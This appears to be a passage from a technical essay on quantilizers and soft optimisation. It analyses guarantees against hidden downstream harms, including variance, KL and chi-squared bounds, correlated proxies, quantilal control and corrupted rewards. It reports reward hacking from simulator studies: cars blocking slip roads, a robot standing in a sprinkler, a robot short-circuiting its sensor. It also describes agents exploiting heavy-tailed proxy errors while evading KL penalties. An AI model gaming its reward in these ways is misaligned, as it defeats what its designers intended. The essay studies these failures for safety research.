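Carey applies the unlimited case to fully general, autonomous tasks because of the downstream effects Taylor described. He takes some consolation from the guarantee for imitation, which he sees as a reason to work on systems that imitate human reasoning, for example by simulating a brain or by splitting hard questions into small ones that a person could answer. He says the disadvantage is that such systems would think faster than people but not better.

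He still thinks quantilizing might suit some narrower tasks where it is enough for the agent to do somewhat better than the people it learned from. The designers would need to have conveyed everything important in the proxy or the demonstrations. The agent would also have to avoid reducing the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody has noticed.

The last of these conditions is the hardest to check, since nobody has a record of unnoticed benefits. It is more plausible for some tasks than for others. If an agent ranks bracket designs by weight and strength, that ranking probably has little to do with which designs help or harm people in a hundred years. But if an agent advises a government on energy policy, its ranking would be closely connected to the distant effects, and a reviewer would have good reason to ask how.

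Carey adds that quantilization may work in practice in many more cases than its guarantee covers, for example when the proxy is fairly close to the true utility. He also tested it in three simulated environments.

### The paralysis argument

Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories in which harms count for more than benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, imagine enchanted dice. If you roll them, you gain $1. A total below the average saves somebody's life, and any other total kills somebody. Most non-consequentialists think the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons to benefit someone else equally, so on their view you shouldn't roll.

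According to MacAskill and Mogensen, driving to the supermarket for milk may change who is born, and therefore who causes and who avoids fatal road accidents for centuries to come. If the deaths you cause count for more than the lives you save, the trip is wrong, and so is almost everything else you might do. If you stay at home, other people will still die in accidents, but many philosophers hold that allowing harm is less bad than doing it. These principles imply that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as an argument against the principles.

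They don't discuss quantilizers, but the arithmetic is almost the same. In the worked example, an ordinary action has an average hidden benefit of 39.9, an average hidden harm of 39.9 and an average visible benefit of 0.5. If harms count w times as much as benefits, its value is 0.5 + 39.9 − 39.9w, which is negative once harms count about 1.3% more than benefits (w > 1.013). A one-sided definition of cost is far more extreme, since it leaves out hidden benefits.

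D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, comes close to making the connection. He points out that a rule against ever causing harm might not permit an AI to do anything, because every action influences many later events, some of which will be harmful in expectation. He therefore defines a safe AI as one that doesn't cause "undue" harm and, for simplicity, concentrates on extreme cases such as human extinction.

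Both arguments also treat doing nothing as special. Taylor's formula measures cost relative to doing nothing, so doing nothing has zero cost by definition. But B is the difference between the distant effects of acting and those of doing nothing. If the designers took going to work as the baseline and measured the cost of staying at home, the difference would be −B, which has the same bell curve, and they would again get 39.9. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a related objection, that someone who sits still also brings about a very particular future. They reply that each event in that future might well have happened anyway, and that people ordinarily regard inactivity as allowing things to happen. This may be a fair account of how people assign responsibility, but it gives an agent's designers no reason to think that switching the agent off leads to a better future.

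The most important reply for quantilizers is that a trip to the supermarket makes nobody worse off in expectation. The trip is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them, and the driver gets some milk. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this as a defence of ordinary morality. They use the philosopher Frances Kamm's example of a town considering an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to the deaths of a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer in expectation, but MacAskill and Mogensen think most people would still object to buying it. Designers who want the highest expected true utility needn't share this objection. They are right to take expectations first, provided the expectation reflects everything the agent's choice depends on.

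MacAskill and Mogensen give a good argument against having the agent ignore every distant effect whose probability is below some threshold. Suppose that pressing a button has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person, and you are about to press it when you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million. You should reconsider, so no single threshold can be right for both cases. The agent also shouldn't ignore an effect just because the causal chain leading to it is long and complicated. In another of their examples, an illusionist has a box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, but he knows that pressing the button on top will kill a person in the front row. Pressing it is clearly wrong. An agent may likewise foresee a distant harm without being able to explain the steps in between.

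*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paralysis argument may not work. If ordinary lives contain far more good than bad, actions that change who is born may be permissible even if harms count for considerably more than benefits. In the worked example, if hidden benefits were on average twice as large as hidden harms, an ordinary action would be wrong only if w exceeded 2. This doesn't help a quantilizer much, because its guarantee must hold even if it discards the actions with the benefits.

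The essay also describes a driver who cuts off a man on his way to rob a bank, so that the robbery happens a few minutes later and somewhat differently. In a sense the driver has caused this particular robbery, but he hasn't harmed the victims, since there would have been a robbery anyway. The essay suggests that changing which child is born may be similar. This reasoning is close to the distinction between changing an outcome and changing its probability, and it seems right for effects that nobody can predict. But if the driver knew that the delay would lead the robber to shoot someone, this defence would fail.

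A more conservative reply is to forbid only harms that people intend or use as a means. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post that credits the idea to David O'Brien, suggests that this might avoid paralysis, because someone who drives to the supermarket doesn't intend any accidents the trip may lead to in the 23rd century. But this rule wouldn't protect anyone from a quantilizer. In Taylor's stock-market example, the agent doesn't aim at the savers' losses, which are exactly the kind of harm that a limit on hidden cost is meant to address. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) also responds to the paralysis argument.

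MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the very long-term future. The expected distant benefits of an action with that aim could outweigh the distant harms. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a future with an astronomical amount of suffering more likely, so anyone who weighs harms much more heavily than benefits would still have to do nothing. The equivalent for an agent would be to include the long-term future in its proxy utility. Its ranking of actions would then depend almost entirely on distant effects, and its designers would have to specify what makes the distant future good, which is much harder than describing a profitable trade.

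## Guarantees that allow for effects of either sign

Designers who can't say what would make the distant future good may still be able to say how large the hidden effects of ordinary actions usually are. Carey's result that only copying people has a guarantee applies when designers know nothing about the size of these effects except their net average. If they know more, a quantilizer can have a guarantee even though the effects may be good or bad. But the guarantee may be too weak to be useful, and a quantilizer may no longer be the best rule.

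### Three assumptions

Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a downstream effect B of +100 and the other half have −100. The net average is zero, while the average absolute size and the standard deviation are both 100. If every effect were a thousand times larger, the net average would still be zero, but the other two figures would be 100,000. Limiting the net average therefore doesn't limit how much an agent can lose by choosing a plan from the wrong half.

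Taylor's k limits the average absolute size of the error. Her guarantee allows for effects of either sign by treating all permitted error as harm. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100, their average absolute size is about 79.8. With q = 0.1, the limit on the loss is ten times that, or 798. If the designers also know that harms and benefits balance, only half of the 79.8 can be harm, and the limit falls to 399.

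Limiting the variance of B gives a different formula. The variance is the average squared distance of B from its mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ.

### The variance bound

Let L(a) = Q(a)/D(a), the factor by which the agent makes an action more or less likely than people do. Its average over the base distribution is 1. If B has an average of m over the base distribution, then the agent's expected B differs from people's by

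Σ D(a) [L(a) − 1] [B(a) − m].

Subtracting m makes no difference to the sum, because L − 1 averages zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product. It can't be larger in size than the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. The root-mean-square of B − m is σ, so the agent's expected B can fall below people's by at most

σ √( Σ D(a) [L(a) − 1]² ).

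For a quantilizer, L is 1/q on a fraction q of the base probability and zero on the rest. The average of L² is q × 1/q² = 1/q, and the average of (L − 1)² is 1/q − 1. The largest possible fall is therefore

σ √(1/q − 1).

With σ = 100 and q = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the limit is 100 × √9 = 300. The fall reaches 300 if every plan in the top tenth has a downstream effect of −300 and every other plan has an effect of about +33. Unlike Carey's limit, this one is finite, but the quantilizer gains only 0.45 in proxy utility.

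| Assumption about B over ordinary actions | Largest loss from B at q = 0.1 | Form of the rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Net average is 0 | No limit | Copying people |
| Average absolute size is at most 79.8 | 798 | Quantilizer |
| Net average is 0 and standard deviation is at most 100 | 300 | Weighting by how far U exceeds a threshold |

The variance bound also grows more slowly as the agent becomes more selective. At q = 0.001, it is about 3,160, while the bound based on average absolute size is 79,800.

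The variance bound is much worse for rare disasters. In the stock-market example, the £1 billion crash gives an average hidden cost of only £10,000 but a standard deviation of about £3.2 million. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the variance bound allows a loss of about £31 million, compared with £1 million for Taylor's bound. Designers who trust both assumptions can use whichever limit is lower. The limit based on variance will usually be lower when large effects are common, and the one based on average size when they are very rare.

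### Weighting instead of cutting off

The sum under the square root is the chi-squared divergence between the agent's distribution and the base distribution, written χ². It is zero if the agent copies people exactly. Because it squares the change in each action's likelihood, making one action 100 times as likely counts for much more than making several actions twice as likely. For the broker with four plans, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 has a χ² of about 2.3. (This is below 1/q − 1 = 4 because the third plan, at the cut-off, gets less than five times its base probability.)

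A quantilizer makes the best action and the barely acceptable one equally more likely. That is right when the agent has to respect a cap on L, but a limit based on χ² works like a charge that rises with L. The agent should keep adding probability to an action until the charge for a little more cancels the advantage of that action's proxy utility. Better actions can bear a higher charge, so they should get more. The best rule is

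L(a) ∝ max(U(a) − b, 0),

where b is a threshold. An action that exceeds the threshold by three times as much becomes three times as likely, relative to its base probability.

The improvement is small. If proxy utility is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule with b at about 0.867 has the same χ² as a 0.1-quantilizer, and therefore the same limit of 300. Its expected proxy utility is 0.956, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. It is 15 times as likely as people are to take the best action, while the quantilizer is 10 times as likely.

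The same inequality shows when a rule can have a better guarantee than imitation. Proxy utility in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.289, so reweighting can gain at most 0.289√χ² in U, while the worst loss in B is σ√χ². If σ is above 0.289, the worst loss exceeds any possible gain, and no rule has a better guarantee than imitation. Some weighting rule does better when σ is below 0.289, but a quantilizer does better only when σ is below 0.25. When σ is 0.1, the best quantilizer guarantees 0.70 and the best weighting rule 0.72. Neither can improve on imitation's guarantee when σ is 100, which is nearly 350 times the higher limit.

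### Infrafunctions

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Diffractor, 2023) places both rules in one family. It replaces the utility function with an infrafunction, which corresponds to a set of possible utility functions. An infrafunction scores each probability distribution over actions by its lowest expected utility under any function in the set. The set might contain every V close enough to U over the base distribution, and the resulting behaviour depends on how closeness is measured.

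If the average absolute difference between U and V is at most ε, the best choice is a quantilizer, as Taylor had shown. If the root-mean-square difference is at most ε, the best choice is to weight actions by how far U exceeds a threshold b. If the difference is at most ε for every action people take, the agent can take whichever of those actions has the highest U. In general, the weight for actions above the threshold is (U − b)^(p − 1), where p is 1 for the average absolute difference, 2 for the root-mean-square and infinite for the maximum. A bound with a larger p is a stronger assumption about the error, so it justifies a more aggressive search.

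Diffractor's root-mean-square limit differs slightly from a limit on variance because it also includes any error in the average of B. This makes the penalty ε√(1 + χ²), which is 316 instead of 300 in the worked example.

The approach also addresses an objection to random choice. An agent with an ordinary utility function never does better by mixing a good action with a worse one, so a clever agent that randomises has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. An agent that cares about the worst case over a set of utility functions has no such reason, because U might be badly wrong about any single action. Diffractor proved that such an agent never expects to do better by switching to a different goal, provided it updates the set in a suitable way.

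One commenter on the post argues that the assumed limit hides most of the difficulty, which is finding a base distribution that satisfies it. If the average error is small over the base distribution, a normal quantilizer is stable too, because it will hardly ever build a harmful maximiser. Large downstream effects make such a distribution harder to find.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

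Designers may find it easier to judge whether a proxy generally rises and falls with what they want than to quantify its errors. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a guarantee on this kind of correlation. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0, over the situations and actions that arise under some base policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy has the same role as a base distribution. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

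Let G_U and G_V be the agent's average gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Their theorem is

G_V ≥ (1/r) [ G_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part that is correlated with the true reward and a remainder that isn't. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the agent's apparent gain. If the apparent gain is larger than that, some of it must be a gain in true reward. A designer can measure G_U and estimate χ² without seeing the true reward, but needs to know r.

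Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter total commuting time. An agent trained only on the proxy had its cars block the motorway slip roads, which kept traffic on the main road moving freely but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. A pandemic simulator's proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and a diabetes simulator's proxy gave saving money on insulin more weight than the patient's health. For chatbot training, a small model of human preferences was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. In the last environment, a simple grid, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

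In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse than the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better. The last two columns show the best result with each kind of penalty for departing from the base policy. The KL penalty is the usual one for language models.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Best with KL penalty | Best with χ² penalty |
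|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the worst failures. The χ² penalty did better in four environments, but only slightly in three of them. Penalising changes in how often each situation arose, rather than changes in the agent's choices, improved results more than switching between the two penalties did. In the diabetes simulator, for example, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but its patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

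The results in the table make both penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do. All the harms also appeared within the simulation, so the results provide little evidence about effects that take decades.

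Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the guarantee. They train the agent against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy, and they found an exact formula for it:

G_V ≥ r G_U − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_U²).

They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, and steadier performance as the true correlation varied. In a variant for rewards built from known features, the designers can also see which features the worst case depends on.

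The two bounds differ greatly when the correlation is weak. In the worked example with σ = 100, U and V have a correlation of about 0.003 if B is unrelated to U. For a 0.1-quantilizer, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem then allows a loss of about 50,000, far more than the simple variance bound does. The formula from Liu and colleagues allows a loss of 256. The loss can still be large because B may be uncorrelated with U over the whole ranking but drop sharply at the top.

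A gentler rule avoids this loss. Suppose the agent is 2U times as likely as people are to take each action, so that it takes an action with U = 1 twice as often and never takes one with U = 0. Its expected B is the average of 2U × B under the base distribution. If U and B have zero correlation, this equals the average B under the base distribution, however large σ is. Expected proxy utility rises from 0.5 to 0.667, and no change in expected B offsets the gain. A quantilizer can guarantee an improvement in this example only if r is above 0.5.

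However, a correlation of only −0.0029 between U and B cancels the gain, and this correlation is about as hard to rule out as the one that cancels a quantilizer's gain.

### The KL penalty and heavy tails

Companies that train language models on human preferences usually start with a reference model and reward it for answers that people are predicted to like. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, treats this penalty as the core safeguard against optimising the reward too hard, and notes that many others have come and gone. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

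KL = Σ Q(a) ln[Q(a)/D(a)],

which is the average, over the agent's own choices, of how much it has raised their log-likelihood. For a quantilizer it is ln(1/q), or about 2.3 when q = 0.1.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best rule weights each action by e^(U/β), so probability rises exponentially with proxy utility, whereas with a χ² penalty it rises linearly above a threshold. The KL penalty is smaller for extreme changes because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. If an agent makes an action a million times as likely, each use of that action counts as about 14 in the average that gives the KL divergence, and as about a million in the average that gives χ².

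This tolerance is harmless if very large hidden effects are rare enough. When B follows a bell curve, its average can fall by at most σ√(2 KL). In the worked example, this limit is 215 for a 0.1-quantilizer, compared with 300 from the variance bound. For q equal to one in a million, the limit is about 526, compared with about 100,000.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write proxy reward as true utility plus an error, so a large error makes an action look far better than it is. They study errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that an agent can then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward, with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true utility is no better than the reference model's.

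The agent does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely taking an action with an enormous error. If the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the agent raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average error goes up by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The χ² divergence is about 100 million, so a χ² penalty would easily prevent this.

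Even a χ² penalty fails to limit the average error if the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite. For example, if the probability of an error above t is 1/t^1.5, an agent can reach any average error while keeping χ² arbitrarily small by going far enough into the tail. A quantilizer's cap on L still limits the average error in this case, because it only requires the average absolute error to be finite. The KL penalty therefore needs the strongest assumption about extreme errors, and the quantilizer needs the weakest.

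Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the proxy reward prevents the version of the problem they describe, but the cap doesn't limit hidden harm. If B has the same heavy tail on its harmful side, an agent could lose about 15 in true utility at a KL divergence of 0.0003, even if the proxy never exceeds 1.

A quantilizer may also bring little benefit when the error in its proxy reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random from all actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves. If the error is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail, average true utility returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because almost every action above a very high threshold is there due to its error. The cap on L still prevents unlimited damage, but it doesn't make the quantilizer useful. If the error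 is independent and light-tailed, average true utility can instead rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two models that score chatbot answers, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 ordinary generated texts looked roughly like a bell curve, although the results for random strings of text were less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13. This suggests that the errors in these scores had light tails. But both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the tests measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors probably aren't independent of true utility in practice.

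Later work has mostly tried to choose the penalty to fit the rewards. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the upper tail of the rewards separately for each question put to a language model. Their method behaves more like one with a KL penalty when high-scoring answers are rare. When many answers score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, it becomes more cautious and behaves more like one with a χ² penalty. They report better results than any fixed choice on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the reward that an agent gains under a KL penalty, and a proof that averaging several reward models reduces the harm from their errors.

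Neither method would do much about distant effects. Hsu and colleagues estimate the tail of the proxy, which may be well behaved even when B is not. Averaging reward models helps when they make different mistakes, but they will all leave out an effect fifty years away if they all learned from people who couldn't foresee it.

### Cutting off the top of the ranking

None of the three assumptions supports Altair's suggestion of discarding the highest-ranked actions as well as the lowest. Any band that contains a tenth of the base probability has a χ² of 9, so the variance bound is 300 wherever the band lies in the ranking. Moving the band down the ranking lowers U without changing the limit on B.

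Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, found an assumption that does support it. His agent has a range of guesses about the true utility of each plan, and the range can be wider for some plans than others. The designers test these guesses on examples they set aside, which gives them a limit on how badly the guesses fit ordinary plans on average. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case utility, given that limit. When the range of guesses is wide enough for the highest-scoring plans, the best distribution leaves those plans out.

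Gillen's method sets the amount of optimisation from a measured quantity, which seems better than choosing q by hand. But he assumes that true utility lies between 0 and 1 and that designers have examples labelled with their true utility. For a plan whose main effects arrive in fifty years, that label wouldn't exist until then.

Gillen and others worked through several cases in *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). In one, some actions had much noisier proxy scores than others, and the agent saw only the score. A modestly positive score was good evidence that an action was good, but a very high score almost certainly came from a noisy action, so expected true utility fell back towards the average. In another, errors came from three sources with different typical sizes, and expected true utility rose and fell several times as the score increased. Removing only the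 highest-scoring actions would have left the dips at lower scores in place.

Choosing the action with the highest expected true utility given its score would handle all these cases, but the team found that wrong beliefs about the errors can bring back the original problem.

Dropping the top of the distribution also has practical limits. One person replying to Altair in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* accepts that it is fine for stacking blocks, but points out that a cure for cancer is an unlikely result of ordinary behaviour, so an agent restricted to fairly common actions won't find one. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* doubts that moving to a lower band would help much, because most pools with bad actions at the top will have some lower down as well. This seems especially likely for downstream effects. Asbestos, for example, ranked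 well as a building material without being the most extreme option.

### What designers would have to know

Designers can get some idea of the net average of B by asking whether ordinary activity makes the world better or worse, although people disagree even about that. But knowing the average doesn't help them choose q. The limits that do help depend on the size of B, and a record of past actions is as poor a guide to that size as it is to k.

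But they may not need to know the full size of B. If an agent's choice depends only on certain information, the part of B that can't be predicted from that information averages out, so the σ in the variance bound can be the standard deviation of the predictable part.

In the worked example, suppose that every effect is either +100 or −100 and that the ranking is related to B only through the agent's forecasts. If the agent predicts the sign correctly 50.1% of the time, the predictable part of the effect has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.25 for a quantilizer. With q = 0.4, the guaranteed value is then about 0.555, slightly better than the 0.5 from copying people. If the agent is right 50.15% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3, and no rule has a better guarantee than copying.

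Designers could try to measure an agent's foresight by having it forecast the effects of past actions, but they could check the forecasts only over periods short enough that the results are already known. They would also have to rule out unnoticed regularities, such as the link between asbestos and cancer before it was discovered, because these count towards σ even when the agent's forecasts omit them.

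## Many decisions in a row

The guarantees discussed so far cover a single choice, but a trading agent might make thousands a year. If it quantilizes each choice, no single action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but a sequence of actions can become more likely by a much larger factor.

### Two games or one

Taylor gave an example with two games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution, which describes an ordinary player, gives every number the same chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats the games separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. An ordinary player does this in both games once in 64 attempts on average. If all the hidden cost comes from pairs of numbers in this range, the quantilizer's expected cost is 64 times the ordinary player's.

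The agent could instead treat the two games as one decision and draw at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Only an eighth of these pairs have both numbers above 0.875, so the expected cost is 8 times the ordinary player's. No other cost function can raise this multiple, because the single-choice bound applies to the pair. But the agent also scores less than it would by quantilizing each game separately, averaging 1.67 over the two games instead of 1.875. An ordinary player averages 1.

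For n separate choices, the limit on cost is (1/q)^n. An agent with q = 0.5 avoids only the worse half of its options each time, yet after 20 choices the limit is 2^20, or about a million. The table compares several ways of playing 20 of Taylor's games.

| Method | Expected total score | Limit on cost, as a multiple of an ordinary player's |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the base distribution | 10 | 1 |
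| Each game separately, q = 0.966 | 10.3 | 2 |
| All 20 games together, q = 0.5 | 11.0 | 2 |
| All 20 games together, q = 1/12,000 | 15 | 12,000 |
| Each game separately, q = 0.5 | 15 | about 1,000,000 |

Quantilizing the whole plan reaches a score of 15 with a limit on cost nearly 90 times lower than quantilizing each game separately. But at any reasonable q, it applies only a small, fixed amount of selection, however long the plan is. With q = 0.5, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of games. Over 10,000 games, the gain is about 23, or 0.0023 per game, compared with 0.25 per game for an agent that quantilizes each game separately.

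A whole plan must also specify, from the start, how the agent will respond to whatever happens along the way. If the agent samples a plan, sees how the first month goes and then samples a new one, it has quantilized twice.

### Costs that add up and costs that don't

Taylor considered an assumption that would make separate quantilizing acceptable, which is that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate choices:

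c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂).

Quantilizing multiplies the expected value of each term, and therefore of the sum, by at most 1/q. With q = 0.5, the expected cost of an agent's 20 choices is then at most twice, rather than a million times, that of 20 ordinary ones.

She also showed how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another system records the trades, and one particular sequence of a million trades will cause it to do something disastrous. No single trade does any harm, and the agent can at most double the probability of each one. The additive assumption therefore implies that an agent which always produces this sequence does at most twice as much expected harm as an ordinary trader. In fact, it is 2^1,000,000 times as likely to cause the disaster, because an ordinary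 trader would produce the sequence by chance only once in 2^1,000,000 attempts.

Taylor didn't expect an agent that quantilizes each trade independently to produce such a sequence, since something would have to coordinate the trades. Her intuition was that independent quantilizing is usually not dangerous. She left open whether some condition on cost would allow independent quantilizing and still rule out the coordinated sequence.

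But a harmful pattern can be much simpler than this. Suppose a person typically buys shares in a certain small company on one day in ten, and the proxy ranks this as the best trade every day. A 0.1-quantilizer will then buy the shares every day, without any scheme to accumulate them. One purchase is harmless, but after a hundred the agent may hold so many shares that it can set their price. A person who decided independently each day would buy on all hundred days with a probability of only 10^-100.

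### Whether downstream effects add up

The butterfly effects of two actions aren't additive. Once one late departure has changed who is on the road, a second will have different consequences than it would have had alone. In the extreme case of the long list of numbers, someone who chooses every number decides whether the total is odd or even.

This doesn't matter when nobody can foresee the effects and the ranking is unrelated to them, because every sequence of actions has about the same expected effect. It matters for effects that an agent can foresee, or that correlate with its proxy. Some of these effects roughly add up across decisions. If an agent chooses the insulation for houses in a hundred different towns, the total harm to the residents is close to the sum of the harms in each town. Repeating such choices leaves the average result per choice unchanged but makes luck less important.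 In the earlier worked example, a correlation of −0.1 between the ranking and B lowers B by an average of about 17.5 per choice, or 17,500 over 1,000 independent choices. Luck would typically change that total by only about 3,200, so the agent is almost certain to do harm overall.

Other effects depend on thresholds. One large withdrawal seldom brings down a bank, but many withdrawals in the same week may. Another example is steering a storm with repeated pushes. Suppose people would push left or right with equal probability each time. They would make the 20 pushes needed to steer the storm about once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each push with q = 0.5 could make them every time, if its proxy rewarded the storm's position. The guarantee is therefore weakest over long sequences of choices, which also give an agent its best opportunity to steer events.

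The variance bound also weakens, though more slowly. For a single choice with q = 0.5, the average downstream effect can fall by at most one standard deviation. For 20 such choices, if we don't assume that their effects add together, the limit is √(2^20 − 1), or about 1,024 standard deviations of their combined effect.

### Quantilal control

Taylor's additive assumption treats the choices as separate games, but most real choices affect the situations an agent faces later. Suppose that a human trader who has no debt borrows money on 1% of days, and that a trader in debt pays it off on 9% of days. In the long run, the trader is in debt 10% of the time. An agent that borrows on 2% of days and pays off its debt on 4.5% of days is in debt 31% of the time. The agent is never more than twice as likely as the human to make any given choice, but it spends about three times as long in debt, exposed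 to any harm that debt causes.

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control addresses this by limiting how often the agent is in each situation, rather than how often it makes each choice. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions, and where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known proxy reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designers choose a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a human trader, and assume that its average penalty over time is at most η. This average can give less weight to later states.

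The quantilal policy is the one with the best guaranteed value, which is

expected proxy reward − η × max [Z_agent(s) / Z_reference(s)],

where Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, and the maximum is over all states. For the agent that is in debt 31% of the time, this subtracts about 3.1η. The formula has the same form as the single-choice guarantee, expected U − k/q, with the largest ratio in place of 1/q. But there is no simple recipe like drawing from the top fraction q, because an agent can't spend its time in any mixture of states it likes. It may have to pass through a poor state to reach a good one.

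Kosoy proved that the agent can always do as well as possible with a rule that depends only on the time step and the current state, so it doesn't need to remember its past. If the weight given to later rewards falls by a constant percentage at each step, the rule doesn't need to depend on the time step either. Both results also hold for ordinary maximisers. Unlike a maximiser, however, a quantilal policy generally needs to randomise. The best guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards and probabilities, and it approaches a limit as the agent becomes more patient, provided the reference policy doesn't depend on the time step either.

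Kosoy also gave a linear programming algorithm that finds the best guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Her original version found a policy as close to the best as the user wanted, and she later noted that an exact solution is also possible in polynomial time. Planning with this guarantee is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. However, the algorithm requires a complete description of the decision process in advance, and Kosoy left the problem of learning the process from experience for later work.

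The penalty applies to individual states, so it counts harm from a pattern of actions only if the states record that pattern. To detect a harmful sequence of 20 purchases and sales, the designers need a separate state for each of about a million possible histories. The algorithm takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number doubles with each extra trade. A human trader also spends very little time in any one of these histories, so if an agent aims for one, the ratio of its time there to the human's is enormous. This brings back the factor of (1/q)^n.

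Large two-sided effects are a problem here as well. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the proxy overstates true utility under the reference policy, counting cases where it understates utility as zero. If the effects are as large as in the worked example, η is about 40, while proxy reward never exceeds 1. The best policy then spends exactly as much time in each state as people do, and even its guaranteed value is far below zero.

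### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits the number of misleading states instead of their average penalty. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1, but in some states the reward it observes differs from the true one. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

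Without any assumptions, no agent can do well, because the shower might be the only place where the sensor works. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. They add three assumptions that make the environment easy:

- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are common: for any h between 0 and 1, at most a fraction h of the states have a true reward below h.

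The third assumption implies that at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Their quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least h, goes there and stays. At least a fraction 1 − h of all the states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − h). If the agent avoids the corrupt states, it receives at least h at every step. Its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets per step than the best possible agent, is therefore at most

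1 − h[1 − f/(1 − h)].

The limit on regret is lowest when the threshold h is 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. The limit is then 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If 10% are corrupt, the limit rises to about 0.53. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because it may settle in a corrupt state whose true reward is zero. An agent that tries to work out the true rewards from the observed ones can also have a regret close to 1.

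The agent makes many decisions but quantilizes only once, when it picks the state where it will stay, so its guarantee doesn't weaken over time. But a bad draw is permanent. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent has up to a 3% chance of spending the rest of its existence in a corrupt one.

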